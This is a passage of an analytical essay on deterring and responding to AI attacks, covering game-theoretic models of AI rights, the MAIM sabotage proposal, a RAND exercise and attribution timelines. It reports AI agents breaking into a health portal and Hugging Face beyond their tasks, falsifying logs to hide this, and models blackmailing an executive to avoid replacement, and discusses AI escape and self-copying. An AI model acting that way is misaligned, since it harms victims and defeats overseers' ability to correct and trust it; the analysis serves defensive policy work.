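| **AI leaves them alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

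If the humans attack, the AI scores 1,000 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. If they stay peaceful, it scores 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The humans also score higher by attacking, whatever the AI does, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't change its choice, because it already expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it.

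Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off is too fragile a remedy. Suppose a successful attack on the AI is worth 5,000 to humans. If they promise to exploit the AI rather than destroy it, they might give up 1,500 of that. The AI then prefers obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and the humans still do better than by leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000). But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, no promise satisfies both sides, because the humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting and would end up with less than the 3,000 they'd get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because the humans would do better by breaking it.

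Trade makes both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. (It couldn't enforce a treaty in which each side promised never to destroy the other, because after a breach there might be no court left.) If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades:

3 × 1,667 = 5,001

At that point each side has gained more than it could have by attacking. If an AI has money and customers, a court can also take them away. Courts could fine it for small offences and ban it from some kinds of business for serious ones.

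This calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance before each new trade that humans will shut it down and leave it with nothing more. Even an endless series of trades is then worth only:

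3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

That is less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, however long the trading lasts. For trading to be worth more with these numbers, the chance would have to be below 6 in 10,000. This doesn't refute the proposal, because real trade might be worth far more than 3 a time, but the proposal depends heavily on the AI trusting people to keep their word for a very long time.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace isn't guaranteed even in their model, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. They would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a sign of good faith. They also cite research that finds less violence between groups and countries that trade with each other. There are famous exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

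One objection is that rights would let an AI grow rich enough to win a war it would otherwise have lost. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would come with duties. An AI would be barred from improving itself without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and it would have no right to copy itself freely or keep its work private. They add that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. This second reply is the weakest step in their argument, because the certainty of attack comes from the scores they chose. If many such AIs would never have attacked, giving them wealth could add to the danger.

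People might also run out of things to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the reason a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. An AI that is better at everything may still pay people to maintain its servers, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. But they concede that the argument fails if the AI lacks something people need to live, such as energy, because it would then gain more by taking the energy than by hiring people.

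Giving AIs rights could also make an emergency shutdown harder. Future of Citizenship argues that a mandatory shutdown is compatible with rights if the process is fair and independently reviewed, since governments also imprison people who have rights. The review would have to come after the shutdown, because a copy with a fast network connection can transfer itself out of the building in about eight minutes.

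It is too late to set up these measures once power stations are failing. By then, defenders could only offer to pay the AI to stop, and ransoms have a poor record. In 2024 the American company Change Healthcare paid criminals about $22 million after an attack on its payment systems, and a second group then demanded more money for the same stolen data. An AI with copies running in many places could cause the same problem if one copy took the payment and the others did not abide by the deal.

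### What the measures can do to each attacker

Legal and economic measures may be enough to stop an attack by a **hosted AI**. If the operator is in the defenders' country, a judge or minister can order it to shut the AI down within a day, and the police can enforce the order if it refuses. An operator abroad is harder to reach, but if it sells in many countries, their governments can cut it off from its bank accounts, customers and chip suppliers there. An operator is difficult to stop if it does little business outside its own country and its government protects it.

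In a **state-directed AI attack**, the defender knows which government to pressure, but the pressure may not stop the attack. Western governments blocked about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the war continued. Sanctions are more likely to work when the government cares more about what it would lose than about the attack. Offering the AI rights would do little if it only follows the government's orders.

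A **dispersed AI** leaves defenders with no one to sue, but they can still use the law to act against the machines it runs on. In April 2021 a court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. Similar warrants could cover copies of an AI, though each would be valid in only one country. Defenders might cut off the funds of an AI that rents servers, or trace it through its payments, but an AI that hijacks servers doesn't need to pay for them. If even one government refused to cooperate, perhaps because it hoped to use the AI, copies there could keep running and spread again after other countries had removed theirs.

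## Can the threat of escalation deter an AI, or the state behind it?

A government that shelters copies of an AI has territory, money and officials that other governments can threaten. It is much less clear whether anyone can threaten the AI itself. A threat that persuaded the AI to hold back would be very useful, because defenders wouldn't have to find every copy.

### What a threat needs

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a checklist for deterrence between states. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line, and the defender must be able to explain that line and see when the target crosses it. The defender also needs the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened loss must exceed what the target would gain, and the target must take gains and losses into account.

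Deterring an AI depends mostly on whether it values something the defender can reach, understands the threat, believes it, and expects the defender to leave it alone if it holds back. MIRI's checklist omits the last condition, probably because governments can usually take it for granted. For example, the United States has long hinted that it might fight if China invaded Taiwan, and Chinese leaders don't expect it to do so if they don't invade.

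| Condition | Government directing an AI | Hosted AI | Dispersed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values something within reach | Yes | Unknown, though its operator does | Unknown, and few copies may be within reach |
| Understands the threat | Usually | Probably | Probably, if the warning reaches every copy |
| Believes the threat | Depends on the defender's record | Yes, if people can cut its power | Not if it knows they can't find it |
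| Expects safety if it holds back | Usually | Doubtful | Very doubtful |

A government comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it may not believe the threat. Governments have mostly responded to hacking with sanctions, so an attacker may expect nothing worse next time.

The easiest condition for an AI to meet is understanding the threat, since it can read a published warning as well as a government minister can. But one copy of a dispersed AI can't necessarily guarantee how the others will behave. If one copy accepts the defenders' terms and another then attacks a power station, the defenders will presumably try to delete both, so the first copy gains nothing by complying.

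An AI may also judge a threat better than the people making it, because it knows where its copies are. If the defenders have found only one in ten of the sites where it runs, a threat to bomb its computers won't deter it much. Shutting down the internet worldwide or setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would hurt the defenders so badly that the AI could reasonably expect them not to carry out the threat.

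A threat to cut a hosted AI's power is believable, but staff who can cut the power should do so without warning. Threatening an AI makes sense mainly for defenders who can harm it but not stop it.

### What could an AI lose?

The best reason to think threats could deter an AI is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make a company rich would both have reason to avoid shutdown, even without feeling fear.

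Some evidence suggests that today's models respond to the prospect of shutdown. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers handled email at a fictional company. Many discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and they tried to blackmail him. The testers had deliberately ruled out harmless alternatives, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use. The results are also discouraging for deterrence, because the prospect of shutdown made the models do harm instead of holding back.

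The threats defenders could use depend on what the AI values. If it values continuing to run, they could threaten to shut down its copies. But an AI with 10,000 copies might accept losing 1,000 to carry out the attack, since the survivors have the same abilities and goals. It might not prefer one copy's survival to another's. Only a threat to nearly all the copies would then deter it, and defenders who could carry out that threat could disable the AI instead of trying to deter it.

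Threatening an AI's computing power or money might work better if its plans require a large operation. Defenders wouldn't have to find everything, because each server room they closed would leave the AI with less computing power. However, an AI that only wanted to cause a blackout might not care what it had left afterwards.

Defenders could also threaten the goal itself. Suppose an AI escaped its operator's control while trying to increase the operator's profits. A government could threaten to fine the company into bankruptcy, and the AI might stop. (It has no cities or population to threaten, but in this case it has a company.)

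This would work only if the defenders knew the goal. Epstein doubted that Washington knew what the Kremlin valued, though Washington had decades of speeches and decisions to study. People have much less evidence of what an AI values. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice. An AI that understood deterrence would also have a reason to hide what it valued.

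Denial requires less of the defenders, because they don't need to know what the AI values. But an AI that finds the power stations well protected this year may wait until the defenders are less vigilant, or attack the water supply instead.

### If holding back changes nothing

An AI that values its survival, and understands and believes the threat, could still attack because it expects people to shut it down whatever it does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI values continued operation at 100 and the attack at 30, and gets the 30 even if people shut it down afterwards. Let *a* be the chance of a shutdown if it attacks, and *h* the chance if it holds back.

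Holding back is worth (1 − h) × 100

Attacking is worth 30 + (1 − a) × 100

The AI does better to hold back only if:

(a − h) × 100 > 30

If *a* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1, holding back is worth 90 and attacking 40, so the threat works. If *h* is also 0.9, holding back is worth only 10, while attacking is still worth 40. Even a threat of certain shutdown would then fail, because attacking would still be worth 30. With *a* at 0.9, the threat works only if the AI thinks its chance of shutdown after good behaviour is below 0.6.

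That is a lot to ask. A government that discovered an AI running outside anyone's control would almost certainly try to delete it, even if it had done no harm, because nobody could be sure what it would do next. An AI trained on human writing would probably expect this. The AI that Salib and Goldstein describe attacks for the same reason. A successful attack might even lower *a* by crippling the people trying to shut the AI down.

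Defenders could try to lower *h* instead, but a promise to leave an escaped AI running would be reckless to keep and therefore hard to believe. A smaller promise might be more credible. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models, with few exceptions, for as long as the company exists. A government could similarly promise to store an AI that surrendered and threaten to delete one that attacked. Storage is cheap, but nobody knows whether an AI would care about being stored. Offers of rights or payment could also give it something to lose, but they have the problems already described.

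### Threatening whoever builds it

Deterrence may be more useful earlier, while the AI is still a project that a government or company can stop. The best-known scheme of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. It is meant to stop a state from building superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

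*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to start.

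The sabotage would begin with covert interference in the AI's training, then move to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. It could escalate further to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and agree to inspections. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and leave them vulnerable enough to sabotage.

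The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance of the Cold War, but the threat is different. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable an AI project before the project succeeds. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a government may fear sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible.

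MAIM depends on several assumptions. The first is that states believe coming second in the race to superintelligence would be disastrous. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which separates the argument into its premises, begins with whether China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reaches superintelligence. It stresses that the size of the gap between them matters more than who arrives first. States must also notice a rival's dangerous project in time, be able to damage it seriously, and prefer the risk of war to being dominated. Finally, the rival must prefer stopping the project to fighting.

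Michael Mazarr of RAND rejects the first assumption in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance will let one country dominate the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do all the research on their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. Nobody can settle this from past experience, because no such process has run to its end. But states might act merely because they fear such a lead, as Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear power in a first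 strike.

### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI development has no equally clear event. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China should strike if the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do research without people. They think this would be recognisable and would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to intervene.

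MIRI thinks that is about the last possible moment to react. An AI that writes software for its developers today might soon be doing their research, with no obvious break between the two. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model can do, and they can make a model more capable after its training ends. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. They point out that the American threat of a nuclear response to a cyberattack is vague, yet no one has taken down the American power grid.

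The fact that no one has taken down the grid is weak evidence of deterrence, since perhaps no one capable of it has wanted to. It may also count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of nuclear threat to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack. If a vague threat protects power stations, it could protect data centres too, which would make the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on hard to believe.

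### Finding the project and stopping it

A state also has to see what its rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that counting chips and data centres can lead a state to overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a better method that needs fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

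*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could make threats unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and MIRI expects states to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make MAIM's threats easier to carry out at the right time.

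Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. If a training run goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier saved version. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. MIRI also reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued their work more slowly. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

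Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that the biggest AI sites use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, that the chip supply chain is easy to disrupt, and that a developer that protects itself against all this will fall behind. But this vulnerability may not last, since the strikes of 2026 have already given governments a reason to disperse or bury their data centres.

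Better protection for AI projects would not necessarily make the rivalry safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if projects become very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left. A state would then have no milder way to show that it was serious.

### Reasons to strike early

If each side fears the other is about to pull ahead, waiting for better information may seem more dangerous than attacking on a false alarm. AI Frontiers describes the spiral that could follow, in which each government expects an attack and tries to strike first. Mazarr points out that a side that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked might be able to block the attack, which makes waiting even riskier. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

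Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. In the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would still be able to retaliate, whereas MAIM is built around striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates the temptation to strike, and that agreed steps, warnings and inspections would make strikes less dangerous than unplanned attacks. They may be right about an unrestrained race, but Mazarr is comparing MAIM with a world where both sides promise not to attack.

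Another RAND objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, resembles the problem of the AI that expects shutdown anyway. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. This means that *a* and *h* are almost equal in the earlier calculation.

The threat Hendrycks and Khoja describe gives a state a reason to comply that an escaped AI lacks. It applies to especially dangerous methods, above all the intelligence recursion, so a state that avoids those can keep the rest of its AI industry. I think this is the most important condition for making MAIM work, and it requires the threatening state to leave that industry alone even when it is falling behind.

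### From threats to a treaty

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may become the default between AI powers. It lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These are better examples of disabling a programme than of deterring one, because each government had already started its programme and North Korea still went on to build a bomb.

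Since 2025, some of the discussion has moved from threats between rivals to a treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training worldwide. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would apply to retraining some existing models.

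Such a treaty would fix several of MAIM's problems. It would define the line as a number, inspectors could look for violations by tracking chips, and a country that complied could keep using existing AI. The proposal relies on sanctions as a standard tool against countries that stay out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had gone further in TIME in 2023, writing that the members of such a treaty should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist, and that better training methods could undermine an agreement.

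The treaty would do more to prevent a powerful AI than to stop one that had escaped. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a permitted group could hold:

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

That is enough for a full copy of Mistral's Large 4, which takes up 1,050. Inspectors could find a large operation, but a few copies could run legally in a back room.

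Mazarr, at RAND, instead wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make themselves harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the AI race or slowing it down. This would reduce the temptation to strike first. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would also make it harder for outsiders to shut down an AI that escaped its operator's control inside one.

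The choice between these approaches depends partly on which danger governments fear most. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In a single round, both countries would gain most from cooperation, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

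### When is a threat worth making?

Threats are most promising against a government that controls its AI, because it can call off an attack, it has a lot to lose, and other governments can credibly promise to leave it alone if it stops. Other governments can also try to deter it from building or releasing a dangerous AI, although MAIM's critics give good reasons to doubt that sabotage alone would be enough. A company that still controls its AI is in a similar position, and fines or criminal charges may be enough to make it careful.

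Once a hosted AI has stopped obeying its operator, threats are useful mainly if the operator or its government refuses to let anyone shut the AI down. Defenders should aim those threats at whoever is refusing.

To deter a dispersed AI, defenders would have to guess what it values, reach enough of it to matter, and persuade it that they would tolerate it if it behaved. They can't count on doing any of these. Good defences might make it postpone an attack, and offering to store its weights would take little effort, but the only dependable plan is to disable it. Threatening the government of the country where it was built would achieve nothing if that government had also lost control of the AI, because the government couldn't call off the attack.

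## Can defenders identify the attacker and decide in time?

Defenders have to know what kind of attacker they face before they can choose between threatening a government, calling an operator and hunting for copies of the AI. If they guess wrong, they may threaten a government that has nothing to call off, or ask for help from the government that ordered the attack. In 2025 RAND put several groups of officials and analysts in this position.

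### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the American president's senior security advisers.

In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world, but American intelligence can't tell who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

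In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. A government can hardly confront China and get its help at the same time, because Chinese officials are unlikely to share what they know about the agents while American forces are mobilising against China.

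The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps, which they would take regardless of who was responsible. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. "No-regret" seems too strong a term for isolating data centres, since a shared one may hold hospital records. Unlike a war, though, a mistaken isolation can be undone by reconnecting the data centre.

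The players lacked the means to do much of what they wanted. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how to shut those down without shutting down everything else. They wanted to capture a copy of the AI and study it quickly, but AI companies employ most of the people who could do that. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise a response. Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, ways to stop other states from exploiting the crisis, and a private channel to China that was already in place. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

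The exercise is more useful for uncovering such questions than for predicting what a government would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND's staff drew the findings from notes of the discussions, not from votes, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs. They built the scenario around a loss of control, so the exercise can't show how likely one is. The scenario's most optimistic assumption may be that the players got a definite answer after a week.

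### How long is it worth waiting?

A small calculation shows what such an answer is worth. Suppose defenders think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack. The invented numbers below are the losses the defenders expect from each response.

| | China is responsible | A rogue AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobilise against China** | 20 | 200 |
| **Cooperate with China** | 80 | 30 |

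If they have to choose now, their expected losses are:

Mobilise: (20 + 200) ÷ 2 = 110

Cooperate: (80 + 30) ÷ 2 = 55

If they knew who was responsible, they would choose correctly each time:

(20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25

Knowing the answer therefore saves them 30 units. If the attack does 4 more units of damage every day, they should be willing to wait up to 7.5 days for the answer, which is just long enough for a week's investigation but too short for a month's. If no-regret steps halved the daily damage, they could wait up to 15 days.

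The defenders could also act before they are certain. If *q* is the probability that China is responsible, mobilising is the better immediate choice only when:

20q + 200(1 − q) < 80q + 30(1 − q)

This requires *q* to be above about 0.74. The threshold is high because mobilising against China when it is innocent is the worst mistake in the table.

### How long attribution has taken

Governments have rarely named an attacker within a week. The table measures time from the start of each attack, except for SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that spread through updates to a widely used network management program.

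| Incident | Began or discovered | Identified | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | The US publicly blames North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the US publicly blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| SolarWinds | Discovered 13 December 2020 | The US formally blames Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents, 20 July 2026 | 9 |
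| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI tells the Australian government, 10 September 2026 | 84 |

The older figures overstate how long investigators needed. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the US National Security Agency had already linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence. In January 2018 it reported that the CIA had blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya by November 2017. Governments then took time to agree on a statement with their allies and decide how to respond. In an emergency they could presumably skip some of this, but they would still need weeks to reach even moderate confidence.

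The SolarWinds investigation also began long after the attack did. The hackers had been sending out infected updates since about March 2020, so they had roughly nine months inside some networks before anyone noticed.

### The incidents of 2026

WannaCry's victims saw a ransom demand on their screens, then waited months to learn who was behind it. In Australia, the delay was in detecting the attack. Nobody there noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal, but OpenAI could identify the source once it searched its own records.

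As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The portal publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the agent couldn't get the figures it was looking for, it found a way around the restrictions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

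- **55 days:** OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour.
- **29 days:** It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.
- **9 days:** The news then had to travel from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate national cyber security.

OpenAI attributed the delay between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the email to a public address for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials on 22 September,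 according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

The delay did little harm, because the agent reached only aggregate statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. A hostile agent could have used the same three months to prepare an attack on a more important target.

The Australian government treated the breach as the company's responsibility. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government closed the portal, appointed a taskforce and asked whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. It also asked why its own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later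 admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short". The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

The attack on Hugging Face was larger and came to light much sooner. OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its technical report of August 2026. The nine-day wait is close to the week that RAND's players had to wait. But OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and wanted to know who was responsible, while a victim investigating a dispersed AI would have no such operator to ask.

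Even an operator's records may be unreliable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their actions.

Companies responded before governments did. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and the company announced that month that it had halted outside tests of their hacking abilities. The Press Trust of India reported that after another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause most remaining work in which its most capable models use tools.

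Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in September. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so it wasn't originally a response to the attack.

All these measures targeted companies that admitted what had happened and could stop their agents, so they provide little evidence of how quickly a government could act if the operator denied everything or didn't exist.

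### Is it an attack at all?

In November 2026 American officials had to work out whether an attack had happened at all. Over six days, failures hit Microsoft's email service, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and an internal network at the National Security Agency. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights in one day, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, claimed "98% certainty" that this wasn't a cyberattack. A Republican senator replied that if the failures were all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history.

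IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* reports innocent explanations for the failures. Microsoft found a hidden software defect, and the air traffic network failed while workers were replacing a router. But hackers did break into a hospital, a university and several software companies at about the same time. Nobody has found a link between these intrusions and the failures. A government would probably have been wrong to treat all these incidents as a single campaign or to dismiss them all as accidents.

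### Imitating another attacker

Attackers can lengthen the delay by leaving false clues. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and called themselves the "CyberCaliphate" to suggest they belonged to Islamic State. By June, French investigators suspected Russian hackers. In February 2018 a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had copied a detail from North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed within weeks that this clue was forged, but the US government didn't charge Russian military intelligence officers until October 2020.

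Investigators eventually saw through both disguises, but that helps only if the defender can wait to respond. A false clue has to go undetected only until the crisis ends. If RAND's players had believed for one week that China was responsible, they might have started a war before learning about the agents.

A government could attack with AI and claim that the system had escaped. Baldoni (2026) writes in *Fighting AI with AI* that investigators will have to work out whether someone ordered an AI's harmful behaviour or it resulted from unexpected autonomous action, a malfunction or a hijacking. The victim could receive the same commands in each case, so investigators may need the operator's records, which a guilty government would not share.

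The opposite deception, in which an AI frames a government, is more dangerous. A dispersed AI that understood international politics could lead the United States and China to blame each other for its attack, and so prevent the cooperation that would do most to stop it. No AI is known to have framed a government. Agents at OpenAI have falsified logs to hide their actions, but that is a simpler task.

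Defenders who capture a copy of the AI might learn which company trained it, but not who was giving it orders. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in 2025 China-linked groups used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. A victim who identified only the model would have traced the attack to an American company. When a model's weights are public, its maker may have no record of who used it.

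### Staying below the threshold

An attacker may not need to hide its identity if no single act seems worth a serious response. Schelling called this "salami tactics" because the attacker takes one thin slice at a time. Suppose a government would use force only against an attack that does at least 10 units of damage. An attacker that does 2 units of damage fifty times does 100 in total without ever reaching the threshold. NATO's rule on cumulative attacks is meant to prevent this, but NATO can add up the attacks only if it knows they are part of the same campaign.

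Slow attribution makes the tactic more effective. An attacker that struck once a week could have carried out 31 attacks in the 221 days between WannaCry and the American accusation. An AI that struck once an hour could have carried out 216 in the nine days OpenAI took to trace its agents. Defenders might lose too much to respond effectively before they identify the source of the first attack.

A dispersed AI could also spread small acts among victims who don't talk to each other. A water company might see a faulty pump and a hospital a slow computer, and each might fix the problem without telling anyone. The AI wouldn't have to plan this, since copies working on separate tasks could produce the same pattern. When OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity in Australia, it found that they had tried to get information from several government websites and services. Services Australia hadn't noticed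 the activity on its own portal, and even if it had, it wouldn't have known about the rest.

Defenders could lower the threshold for responding, but they would then react to more accidents. They could achieve more by requiring companies to report small incidents to one office that looks for patterns, because investigating a meaningless pattern does much less harm than retaliating over one.

### Authorising responses in advance

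Even after the facts are known, deciding what to do adds delay. Governments can shorten it by settling in advance who may act and how. Baldoni proposes that companies should have standing permission to take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as suspending an agent, withdrawing its access or isolating the machines it runs on. Within similar limits, defensive AI could block connections and cancel passwords almost instantly. Entering an adversary's computers, or a third country's, would still require a government's approval.

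This division fits the RAND calculation well, because the permitted steps are mostly those defenders would take no matter who was responsible. These steps reduce the daily damage and give investigators time. Under this division, the engineers in the power-station example could have disconnected a plant without waiting for a minister.

The United States has been more cautious about action outside a company's own systems. A White House memorandum of August 2026 lets approved American companies carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal groups, but the government must approve each operation in writing. This requirement protects third countries from mistakes, although an AI that can copy itself in eight minutes may have moved elsewhere before approval arrives.

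Standing permission has risks even inside a company's own network. An automated defence could have mistaken one of November's software failures for an attack and disconnected machines that were still working. An attacker that knew the rules could trigger them, for example by faking an intrusion at a hospital so that the hospital's own defences disconnected it. The attacker might also deceive the defensive AI directly. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks on AI systems in armed forces and critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability, and that researchers have paid little attention to this.

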